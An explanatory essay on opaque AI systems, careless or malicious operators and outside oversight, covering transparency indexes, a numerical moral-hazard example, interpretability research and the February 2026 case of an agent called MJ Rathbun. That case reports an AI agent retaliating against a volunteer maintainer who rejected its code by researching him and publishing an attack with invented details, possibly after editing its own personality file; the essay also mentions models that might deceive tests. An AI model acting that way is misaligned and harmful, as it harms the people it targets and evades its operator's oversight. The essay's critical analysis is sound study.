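# Opaque AI systems, irresponsible operators and oversight from outside

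## What makes an AI system opaque, and who operates it

Nobody can yet look inside a modern AI model and work out what it will do, and many of the people and organisations that run such models take too little care or mean harm. A model is a large mathematical function that a computer has fitted to data. It turns an input, such as a question or a loan application, into an output, such as an answer or a score. Before chatbots became popular, *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) noted that organisations were using automated systems to make decisions about welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment. Companies have since built agents, which are systems that use a language model to browse websites, edit files or update databases with little human involvement.

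### Why a trained network is hard to read

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. If a benefits program refuses a claim, somebody can find and read the line of code that compares income with a threshold. A neural network, the kind of model behind nearly all recent AI, has no such line. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the output to the next layer. In symbols, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes f(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where w₁ to wₙ are its weights and b is another stored number.

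A single unit is easy to follow, but a large language model has billions of weights, and no one set any of them by hand. The developer (the company or group that trains the model) typically starts from random values and runs a procedure that repeatedly adjusts all the weights so that the outputs better match the training data or score higher under a scoring rule. The developer writes the procedure and picks the data, but learns what the finished weights do mostly by testing them. Anyone who holds the weights can recompute every step behind an answer, but they lack a way to turn that arithmetic into reasons a person could check, for example that an applicant's postcode counted against her.

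*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when a competent person could understand it given enough time, but it has too many weights to go through, or the developer retrains it within weeks and makes the review obsolete. It is opaque in principle when no human, including the developer, is in a position to understand it. Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways, while small models and older rule-based programs may be transparent. The term "in principle" may overstate how permanent this opacity is. One reason they give for it is that the relevant mathematics may not be known yet, and researchers have made some progress in reading model internals. It is safer to use "technical opacity" to mean that nobody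 can currently explain a large model's behaviour from its internals in any general way.

An outsider may fail to understand a system for other reasons. In 2016 the scholar Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, lack of expertise, and a mismatch between the mathematics and human reasoning. The distinction is useful because addressing one source does not reduce the others.

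Some systems are opaque because they are kept secret. Cobbe and colleagues mention an applicant in Australia who could not find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from an outside supplier and counted as protected intellectual property. The calculation may have been quite simple, and a disclosure law or a clause in the purchasing contract would have been enough to reveal it.

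Now suppose the supplier had handed over the code. An applicant who cannot program would still not understand the rules, although a programmer working for a tenants' association might explain them to her in an afternoon. The remedy in this case is education or help from an expert. Some writers want to teach the general public to understand models. Cobbe and colleagues object that this puts the burden on the subjects of decisions, who often have little real choice but to submit to them.

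Neither remedy helps with the mismatch. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, releases models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the parameters and run them. Many of the people who do so are experts, but even they cannot tell from the parameters why the model gave one answer and not another. Only better methods for interpreting networks, or choosing a simpler model in the first place, would change that.

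A system can be opaque for more than one of these reasons. For example, a company may conceal a system that nobody could have understood anyway. Cobbe and colleagues add another source, "unwitting opacity", which arises when the people who build or run a system do not think to record how they set it up, tested it and used it. Ordinary record-keeping would fix much of this. These records matter because the fault behind a bad decision often lies outside the model, in the purpose somebody chose for it or in an assumption nobody questioned.

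### From developer to affected third party

Several parties are usually involved between the training of a model and its effect on somebody's life. The operator is the company, agency or private person that configures and runs an AI system for some purpose. The user types the requests or acts on the results. The affected third party may never use the system.

| Party | What they can see | What they can change |
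|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, training data, internal test results; also usage, when the model runs on its own servers | The training, the built-in safeguards and the terms of use; who has access, until it publishes the weights |
| Operator | Its own instructions, data and logs, and the model's outputs; the weights only if the developer has published them | The task, the tools and permissions, the approval steps, the off switch; with open weights, the model as well |
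| User | Their own requests and the answers | The request, and whether to rely on the answer |
| Affected third party | Often only the result, such as a refusal or a score | Very little directly; they can complain or go to court |

One party may fill several of these roles. A developer is an operator when it runs its own models, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, and a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home is both operator and user. Business software tends to involve a longer chain of parties. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces this chain for Breeze, a tool from the software firm HubSpot that businesses use to build agents for routine office work. The business fills in a template, and HubSpot's platform automatically selects a model from OpenAI. By default, a human must approve the agent's actions, but an agent that starts automatically when a record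 changes can work in the background without approval. Each party controls part of the agent and sees little of the rest. HubSpot cannot foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers cannot inspect the model.

Users and third parties may not know that they are dealing with AI. Staufer and colleagues found no documented practice of telling them so by default for 21 of the 30 agents they studied. Six of the agents identify themselves to websites in much the same way as an ordinary Chrome browser.

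It takes little to become an operator. Hugging Face, a site where people publish and download models, has 2.5 million public models and 13 million users, according to figures from Mozilla's chief technology officer in Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026). Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, campaigns for open models. Having an account also does not mean running a system. In Mozilla's survey, only 51 per cent of those who used open models got them into production, compared with 63 per cent for closed models. Still, even a small fraction of 13 million users is many potential operators, and a developer cannot recall a copy that someone has already downloaded.

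Irresponsible operators may be careless or malicious. A careless operator might let an agent alter customer records without requiring approval or keeping a log. A malicious operator wants to cause harm and chooses a model that helps, for example by writing code to break into other people's computers. Safer default settings or some training may well help a careless operator, but a malicious one will switch off the safeguards if he can, so someone else has to block or catch him. Not understanding the model doesn't fully excuse carelessness. Wood and Rebera point out that using an opaque system may be negligent when users can foresee that its unpredictability is likely to lead to danger.

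### Kinds of access and kinds of oversight

How much an outsider can learn about an AI system depends on what the developer or operator lets them examine. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out the terms that most of the debate now uses. Black-box access lets an outsider only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. White-box access lets them examine the model's weights and internal activity, and normally also train the model further as a test. Outside-the-box access gives them documents, training data, code, internal test results, and contact with the staff who can explain them.

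The three kinds of access do not always come together. An operator who downloads an open-weights model has white-box access to it but may know almost nothing about how it was made. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found none with the full account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, asks for in AI. An operator who rents a closed model over the internet has black-box access plus whatever documents the developer publishes. An affected third party often has less than black-box access, because she sees one output about herself and cannot submit a second case to compare it with.

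Official regulation is scrutiny by bodies with legal powers, such as regulators and courts, which can demand documents and impose penalties. Community oversight is scrutiny by people with no official role, such as users, affected groups, volunteers, researchers and journalists, and by local bodies that represent them. Cobbe and colleagues borrow a similar division from Mark Bovens, a scholar of public administration, who distinguishes social accountability to individuals and civil society from legal accountability to courts and administrative accountability to auditors and regulators. In his model, accountability requires a forum that can receive an account and attach consequences to it. A community group can publish its findings and complain, but it can rarely force anyone to reply. Each kind of oversight can also prompt the other. For example, regulators investigated Apple Card, a credit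 card, after complaints that its algorithm was giving men higher credit limits than women.

### How much companies disclose

Two surveys measure how much an outsider can find out without special access. The older is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), came out in December 2025 and was still current in October 2026, when the Brazilian business magazine Exame reported on it in *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Wan and colleagues approached 23 companies and scored 13 of them on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards. Seven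 companies prepared reports about themselves. For the other six, the researchers gathered public information themselves, with some help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average company score of about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people use the models after release. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored zero on the indicators covering basic facts about the model, such as its size and architecture. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a good test result comes from memorization. Companies that publish their models' weights can still score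 poorly, as DeepSeek (32) and Alibaba (26) did.

The average score fell 17 points, from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, but this overstates how much individual companies changed. The researchers replaced many indicators and made others harder to meet, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* also notes. The set of companies also changed. Four were scored for the first time and averaged under 22 points; without them, the 2025 average would be about 49. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher, and the share of contacted companies that agreed to write one fell from 74 to 30 per cent. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its score remained among the highest.

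The AI Agent Index covers products one step further down the chain. Staufer and colleagues used public sources to fill in 45 fields of information for each of 30 widely used agents, as they stood at the end of 2025, and did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

About one field in six was empty across the whole index, but among the safety fields more than half were (135 of 240). The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. An agent's tools and permissions create risks that a test of the model alone will miss. Nine companies did publish scores for what their agents can do. Products for businesses had the most blanks (66 per cent of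 the safety fields), followed by browser agents (60 per cent) and chat agents (44 per cent). The University of Cambridge's announcement, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, called disclosure "dangerously lagging".

An empty field shows only that the researchers found no public information. The company may have tested its agent thoroughly without publishing the results, or it may have tested nothing, and outsiders can't tell which. Both indexes therefore measure secrecy and poor documentation, so a developer could score 100 without knowing why its model behaves as it does.

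The two indexes also reveal rather little about operators. Wan and colleagues asked developers to name the five largest enterprise users of their models and their five largest government contracts, but use and impact were among the topics companies disclosed least about. Staufer and colleagues chose popular products from prominent companies. Neither index includes agents that private individuals build at home around downloaded models.

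## Why opacity and irresponsible operation make each other worse

A careful operator can partly make up for the gaps in what people know about a model. She can test it on past cases first, give it few permissions, require approval for anything she could not undo, and switch it off when it misbehaves. If a careless operator runs a system whose rules anyone can read, other people can at least find the fault and trace it to him. Both protections weaken when a careless or malicious person runs an opaque system. The operator cannot foresee what the system will do, outsiders are less likely to notice harm, victims cannot prove who or what caused it, and a malicious operator can pass off deliberate harm as a malfunction.

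### The operator cannot foresee what the system will do

An operator sets up an agent by writing instructions in ordinary language and connecting it to tools. The instructions leave a lot unspecified, and the operator can learn what the model does in those cases only by trying it, preferably where it can do no damage. A responsible operator therefore tests for a while and extends the agent's permissions gradually. If an operator carelessly grants them all at once, the agent first faces a difficult situation in public, among people who never agreed to be part of a test.

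OpenClaw, free software that became popular in early 2026, makes it easy to run a language model as an agent on a home computer. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, points out that OpenClaw gives agents lasting memory and broad permissions, and that the people who deploy them often do not understand the security implications.

An agent can also lose instructions while it is working. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Summer Yue, whose agent lost her original instruction during "compaction", when agent software condenses a long record of work to fit the model's input. An operator who isn't watching would have no reason to suspect that the instruction was gone.

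### Outsiders are less likely to notice harm

To notice harm, an outsider has to see a bad outcome, recognise it as wrong and connect it with the system. If a lender applies a written rule that marks down certain postcodes, anyone who reads the rule can see the problem for every applicant. With an opaque model, each refusal looks plausible by itself, and the pattern becomes visible only when somebody compares many decisions. A responsible operator would make that comparison, or at least keep the records that let others make it, but an irresponsible one has little reason to do either.

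When an agent runs on its operator's own computer, the operator may hold the only records. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) describes OpenClaw as storing all its data on the user's machine, with no central server between user and agent. Outsiders also struggle to tell how many people are behind the agents they meet. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the security firm Wiz found only about 17,000 human owners, or one for every 88 agents. A researcher showed that a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. As late as November 2026, the researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) was publicly asking whether anyone was collecting examples of agents used for harassment.

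AI may make other kinds of harm easier to notice. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in the United Nations University article *AI Makes It Hard to Hide and Harder to Stay Safe* that AI makes checking cheaper. For example, software can compare a used car's service history, insurance records and sensor readings to find damage that the seller didn't disclose. This works where records exist and the buyer can get them. It would help a regulator examining a bank's loan decisions much more than it would help the target of an agent on somebody's home computer.

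### Victims cannot prove who or what caused it

A victim who has noticed the harm must still show that the system caused it and that a particular person should have prevented it. Marwala describes how the developer can blame the institution that chose how to use the model, the institution can blame the vendor that built the system, the manager can blame the algorithm's recommendation, and the vendor can blame the training data.

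Since a neural network has no line of code to trace, an expert often can't say whether a harmful output came from the training data, the operator's instructions or some interaction between them that nobody intended. All the excuses may remain standing. (Secrecy can leave a victim in the same position even when the program is simple.)

Good logs narrow down the possible causes of harm even when the model is opaque. They record which instructions the agent had, what it did and who approved it. Careless operators tend not to keep logs, and malicious ones may delete them. Without logs, the victim doesn't know what happened inside the model or what the operator did with it. If the operator is also anonymous, she doesn't know whom to accuse.

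### A malicious operator can pass intent off as malfunction

Most people know that AI models sometimes do strange things, so an operator who wants an agent to cause harm can claim that the harm was an accident. Suppose a man wants to drive a rival out of an online project. Without ordering an attack, he can give an agent a combative personality, send it to the places where the rival works, and tell it to handle disputes by itself. If it attacks the rival, he can claim to be surprised. An investigator would find no line of code naming the rival, and the agent's personality wouldn't prove that he intended the attack, because another operator might have chosen the same one for fun.

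The Truthdig essay calls this excuse "responsibility laundering" and argues against legal personhood for AI on the grounds that it would formalise the excuse.

This cover is limited because an unreadable model doesn't hide the messages its operator sent it. A written order to attack would incriminate the operator about as much as an email to a human accomplice. So the excuse works best for someone who controls the only copy of those messages. The same uncertainty also hurts honest operators, who may be unable to prove that their agent really did act unexpectedly.

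### Update opacity

Testing protects an operator only while the system stays as it was when she tested it. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) describes cases where experts cannot explain why the current version of a model gives a different output from an earlier version for the same input. For instance, a hospital's system might rate a scan as low-risk in March and the identical scan as high-risk in April. Retraining can cause such a change, but so can a new data feed, a different threshold or an update to other software.

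Ferrario and Hatherley give three reasons a user may lack an explanation for a change. Nobody may have recorded the change. The record may exist, but the user may be unable to consult it when making a decision, as when a clinician in acute care has no time to look up the documentation. Or the user may read the record but find it too technical or too abstract to help with the decision.

The danger of an update comes mostly from habits that users formed with the old version. They learned when to trust the system and where it tends to fail, and they may go on trusting it in the same way. An auditor's findings may describe a version that is no longer in use. A victim who tries to reproduce the output that harmed her may get a different one, and the operator can blame the update.

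Notifying users of every change would overwhelm them, and stopping all updates would leave the system outdated as the world changes. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore propose thresholds, so that users are told only about changes large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. They find the EU's AI Act too coarse for this purpose. Under its rules for high-risk systems, a change triggers a new assessment if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and affects either compliance or the system's intended purpose. Many smaller changes don't meet this test but can still affect how much a user should trust the output.

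An operator can run the same test cases after each change to a system. This will often reveal a difference in the system's behavior, though it won't explain it. An operator who skips the tests will learn of the difference from complaints, if at all.

### A numerical illustration

Opacity also affects whether an operator bothers to take care. Marwala uses the economists' term moral hazard for situations in which people take risks because they do not bear the full consequences. The following illustration, in which all the numbers are invented, shows how opacity can create such a situation.

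Suppose an AI system can cause $5 million of harm, and the operator pays a $5 million penalty if somebody detects the harm and proves who was responsible. Care costs $100,000, which buys testing, logging and a person to approve risky actions. Without care, the chance of harm is 10 per cent. Care cuts that to 2 per cent in a transparent system, but only to 4 per cent in an opaque one, because its operator cannot foresee every failure.

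The chance that somebody detects and proves the harm also differs. If outsiders notice 90 per cent of harms in the transparent system and can prove 80 per cent of those, the chance is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If both figures are 30 per cent in the opaque system, the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.

A responsible operator counts the whole harm, whether or not anyone would catch her. Taking care is worth (0.10 − 0.02) × $5 million = $400,000 to her in the transparent system and (0.10 − 0.04) × $5 million = $300,000 in the opaque one, so she takes care in both. An irresponsible operator counts only the penalty he expects to pay. Taking care saves him 0.08 × 0.72 × $5 million = $288,000 in the transparent system, so he pays for it, but only 0.06 × 0.09 × $5 million = $27,000 in the opaque one, so he doesn't.

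| Operator | System | What care is worth to the operator | Takes care? | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Transparent | $400,000 | Yes | 2% |
| Responsible | Opaque | $300,000 | Yes | 4% |
| Irresponsible | Transparent | $288,000 | Yes | 2% |
| Irresponsible | Opaque | $27,000 | No | 10% |

Opacity alone raises the chance of harm from 2 to 4 per cent. Irresponsibility alone doesn't raise it, because an irresponsible operator still behaves well for fear of a penalty. An irresponsible operator with an opaque system has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm, which is 6 percentage points more than if the two effects just added up.

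Most of this depends on the fall in the chance of detection and proof. If that chance stayed at 0.72 in the opaque system, care would save the irresponsible operator $216,000, so he would pay for it, and opacity and irresponsible operation would not make each other worse. He takes care in the opaque system whenever the chance is above one in three. With the chance at 0.09, a penalty above about $18.5 million would also lead him to take care, provided that he could pay it.

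The result also depends on the cost of care, since the operator would pay for it in both systems if it cost less than $27,000 and in neither if it cost more than $288,000. The example also assumes that he is entirely indifferent to his victims. If he weighed the harm itself at a quarter of its true value, on top of the expected penalty, care in the opaque system would be worth $102,000 to him, just enough for him to pay for it.

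Opacity does not make irresponsible operators more dangerous if they have little to lose. An irresponsible hobbyist who could pay at most $300,000 would save only 0.08 × 0.72 × $300,000 = $17,280 by taking care, even with the transparent system. He therefore takes no care with either system, and his chance of causing harm is 10 per cent in both cases.

The calculation is different for a malicious operator, because he wants the harm to happen. If he would gain $1 million by causing it, and his expected penalty is $3.6 million with the transparent system and $450,000 with the opaque one, the attack is profitable only with the opaque system. It is hard to find out how often real operators face incentives like these, since undetected harm doesn't appear in any statistics.

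### The MJ Rathbun case

In February 2026 an AI agent published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who had turned down its code. Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts, with about 130 million downloads a month. He told the story on his blog, The Shamblog, in a series of posts that began with *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

Coding agents had been swamping volunteer projects with poor contributions, and matplotlib had adopted a policy that bars them from submitting code, opening issues or posting comments. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026), which compares such policies, found that only matplotlib's combined an explicit ban on agents with stated consequences.

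An account called crabby-rathbun, which used the name MJ Rathbun, nevertheless submitted a change on GitHub, where matplotlib's volunteers work. The change replaced one function with a faster one, and the agent claimed that this cut the running time by 36 per cent, from 20.63 to 13.18 microseconds. Willison notes that the task was labelled "Good first issue", which projects use for work suited to beginners. Shambaugh had spent longer writing up the task than the fix would have taken him, so that a newcomer could learn from it. He closed the agent's request on 11 February with a note that the issue was for human contributors. The maintainers later decided that the speed-up was too fragile to be worth having.

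The agent published a log of its next steps, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). It searched Shambaugh's record on GitHub and found at least seven of his performance improvements that the project had accepted, including one that gave a 25 per cent speed-up. It then published a post of about 1,100 words on its website, calling him a hypocrite, and linked to it from the closed request. The post attributed his decision to insecurity, prejudice and fear of being replaced, and Shambaugh says it presented invented details as fact. The log includes "Research is weaponizable" in its list of lessons.

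The agent later posted an apology but kept submitting code to other projects, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent got its code rejected*. In his second post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database (2026), Shambaugh estimates that a quarter of the comments he had seen took the agent's side. Most of those comments came from places that linked directly to the agent's blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair and attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written. It withdrew the article and admitted that an AI tool had made them up.

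The operator came forward anonymously some days later, and The Shamblog quotes their statement. They described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. It ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data. The operator switched between models from several providers, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. They had told it to set its own reminders to look for projects, submit code, answer comments and write a blog.

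The operator said they supervised the agent mostly with replies of five to ten words, usually answering "you respond, dont ask me" when it reported a comment on its code. They denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. After hearing about the bad reactions, they told the agent to act more professionally. They kept it running for six days after the attack and did not explain why. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which applied only if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh.

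OpenClaw takes an agent's character from a plain text file called SOUL.md, which the agent can edit. The version the operator published describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to stand down when it is right, and to champion free speech. It also includes instructions not to be "an asshole" and not to leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. People who want a model to misbehave usually need elaborate tricks to get past its safeguards, and the file contains none. The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added, so the agent may have added them itself.

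Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted autonomously, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an agent. Nobody has verified the operator's account, and Shambaugh acknowledges that all of it, including the personality file, may be invented.

His best evidence on the last possibility comes from GitHub's activity records, which he analysed in The Shamblog's third post on the case. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, which a human impostor would have found hard to keep up. The attack appeared eight hours in. The 5 per cent allows for the novelty of the attack and for an estimate by researchers at Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54 per cent of the activity on Moltbook. 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes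 about AI generated article* was also cautious, referring to "the alleged AI agent".

The activity records are much weaker evidence on whether the operator gave the order, since one short message during those hours would have been enough. Here Shambaugh relies on the operator's denial, and on the agent's apology and the absence of further attacks, which do not fit a troll. But the operator also stayed anonymous, waited six days and may have wanted attention. Even the 75 per cent doesn't clear the operator, because it includes the possibility that they wrote a combative file and then paid too little attention to what followed, which Shambaugh would put down to negligence or apathy.

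### Which channels the case illustrates

If the operator told the truth, the case is a clear example of failure to foresee. Looking back, Shambaugh finds it easy to understand how such a file could lead to such a post, but someone reading the file beforehand might not have expected anything worse than bad language. The agent may also have edited its own file without the operator's knowledge, and each switch to another model could have changed its behaviour again, which comes close to update opacity. Yet the operator could have prevented the attack without foreseeing it, by requiring the agent to get approval for each post before it went online.

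Shambaugh was well placed to notice the attack, so the case is a poor example of harm that outsiders miss. The agent linked to the attack from the page where he had closed its request, and he knew enough about agents to recognise one. He doubts that the next thousand targets will be as well prepared. The model providers were less able to notice it, because each could see only part of what the agent was doing.

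Proof was the bigger problem. Shambaugh found some clues to the operator's location but kept them to himself to avoid a witch hunt, and he could do little more than ask an anonymous person to shut the agent down. In terms of the numerical example, the operator's expected penalty was probably close to zero. Researchers have also had to work from the outside. *No One to Blame* (2026) applied 20 diagnostic questions about accountability to OpenClaw, using the software's documentation, Shambaugh's report and a security analysis. Where these sources showed no sign of a problem, it recorded the problem as "not detected" rather than absent, because a real deployment might still have it.

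Nobody outside can establish whether the operator directed the attack and passed it off as a malfunction, with the social experiment as a cover story. The model's opacity is only part of the reason. A complete record of the operator's messages would probably show whether they gave the order, and anyone could read it without understanding the model's internals, but Shambaugh had no logs beyond the agent's public activity on GitHub.

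## The view that models must be made inspectable

Some researchers and developers want to make models transparent, so that people can find out what a model will do by examining it. If they succeeded, harm would be easier to foresee, notice and prove, and harder to pass off as a malfunction. Transparency would help with all of these problems, while better logs or higher penalties help with only some.

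Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, makes the broadest case in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He attributes many of AI's risks to opacity. Because he expects AI systems to become central to the economy and national security, he finds it "basically unacceptable for humanity to be totally ignorant of how they work". Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, makes a narrower case about courts, hospitals and lenders in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018).

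People who hold this view recommend different remedies. Rudin wants organisations to stop using unreadable models for serious decisions when a readable one would do as well, while Amodei wants researchers to learn to read the large models that companies already sell. Supporters of open models want developers to publish the weights so that anyone can inspect them.

### Using models simple enough to read

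Rudin calls a model interpretable when its builders restrict its form so that people can follow it, for example by limiting it to a few rules. She contrasts this with the common practice of keeping a complicated model and building a second, simpler one to explain it. A lender might use the simpler model to tell customers that the complicated one gives lower scores to people who are behind on their current debts.

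"Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If the explanatory model matched the original in every case, the lender could throw the original away and use the explanatory model instead. So the two must sometimes differ. If they agree 90 per cent of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and a customer can't tell whether hers is one of them.

Even a second model that gives the same answers may give them for different reasons. Rudin's main example is recidivism, which here means being arrested again after release from jail or prison. Most models that predict it use age and criminal history but don't use race directly. Because both factors are correlated with race in the American data, a second model could imitate the predictions quite well by using race. Explanations based on the second model would then wrongly attribute a black defendant's predicted arrest to his race. Rudin thinks the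 news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, of depending on race. COMPAS may still treat groups differently through the factors it does use, but an imitation can't establish how.

Other explanations leave out too much. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most affected a model's answer. Rudin shows two almost identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "flute".

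COMPAS is a commercial product that uses more than 130 factors, which staff have to enter by hand. Rudin reports that typing errors seem to be common and sometimes decide whether a person gets bail. At an error rate of 1 per cent per entry, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current offence is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to.

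She compares it with a model that a computer derived from data on defendants in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years, and this is all of it:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
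- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The program that found these rules, CORELS, looks for the list with the lowest value of (share of cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules). The number λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it cuts errors by at least one percentage point. Searching every possible list would take far too long, but CORELS can rule out most of them mathematically, and it found the best list for the Broward data in under a minute. That list was about as accurate as COMPAS on the same data, with similar rates of both kinds of error.

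A defendant can check these rules against his own record without an expert, and he can object to them. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record might well ask why the first rule counts against him but not against a woman of the same age. A readable rule can still be unfair, but people can argue about the rule itself instead of about what a hidden model might be doing.

COMPAS is an awkward example of technical opacity, though, because much of the problem is secrecy. According to Rudin, its documentation suggests that people could understand the model if the company published it, because experts designed it by hand.

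Rudin also explains why a company may prefer an unreadable model. The company can charge for each prediction from a complicated secret score, but nobody would pay for a four-line model that anyone can copy. If an error in the score makes a prisoner serve extra years, the company loses nothing. She compares such companies with the credit rating agencies that misjudged mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

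To change these incentives, she suggests that governments ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would require companies to report how accurate an interpretable model would be for the same task. Buyers could then see how much accuracy, if any, they gain by choosing a black box. Either rule would restrain a careless operator, who might otherwise buy whatever system was easiest to install.

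Some companies object that people will game a system they can read. Rudin answers that a good system measures things worth improving. For example, someone who raises her credit score by paying off debts has become a better borrower. Her answer is less convincing for fraud detection, where a criminal who knows the rules can avoid triggering them without becoming more honest.

More seriously, Rudin's claim that simple models do as well as complicated ones applies mainly to data organised into meaningful columns, such as age, income and number of arrests. Many decisions about welfare, credit and bail use data of this kind. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods she compared differed in performance by at most 1 per cent, and reading the models helped her team correct the data. But nobody has a simple model that can write software or hold a conversation,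 so her ban would not have affected an agent like MJ Rathbun.

When nobody can read a system, Wood and Rebera suggest relying more on the people who use it. In their example, security software wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. If a member of staff has to decide what happens next, she can watch the video, see that he has no weapon and let him go. They argue that someone with good judgement and a basic knowledge of the system can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. That may be true of a well-trained professional, but an irresponsible operator by definition lacks this judgement or doesn't use it.

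### Reading the internals of large models

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a trained network represent. Amodei writes that they began with image models, where they found single units that responded to recognisable things, such as wheels or cars. Language models were harder to interpret because most units responded to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. This happens because a model can store more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over many of them.

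Researchers then used a technique called a sparse autoencoder to find features, which are combinations of units that correspond to a single concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its mid-sized models, including one for music that expresses discontent. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of them.

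Researchers can also trace how features affect one another. When someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which combines with one for "capital" to produce "Austin". Researchers call such a chain a circuit. By April 2025 they had traced only a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expects there to be millions.

Amodei argues that better tools of this kind would help with both accidents and misuse. At present, a developer can't rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, since a deceptive model might behave well in tests. The developer also has to try tricks on a model to find out which ones get it to ignore its safeguards. If researchers could see what a model knows and how its safeguards work, they might be able to block all such tricks systematically. Amodei compares the tool he wants to an MRI scan,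 which a developer would run before and after trying to fix a fault.

He bet that such a scan would be possible within five to ten years, and Anthropic set itself the goal of detecting most model problems reliably by 2027. He worried that this might be too late, because he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027. But he opposed making the scans compulsory for the time being, because nobody knew what a law should require companies to do. He wanted governments instead to restrict chip exports to China, to gain time, and to require developers to disclose their safety practices. Anthropic has an interest in this advice, since it sells AI models and hopes to profit from interpretability, but a regulator probably could not have enforced a test that did not yet exist.

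*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, introduced a method for studying a model's internal state. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, its state at a given token is a long list of numbers. The researchers measured how a tiny change in those numbers would affect the model's later output. They averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts to separate a general tendency to produce a word from the peculiarities of one text.

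The researchers computed J = average of ∂h_final/∂h, where h is the list of numbers at some layer and h_final is the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. To read a new state, they multiplied it by J and applied the model's usual last step, which turns numbers into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the state makes the model more likely to say at some point, even if it never says them. The researchers named their method the Jacobian lens because a table of such derivatives is called a Jacobian.

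Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives a simple example. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude answered "8". The lens showed "spider" partway through the calculation, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed Claude's answer to "6". This suggests that the pattern helps produce the answer.

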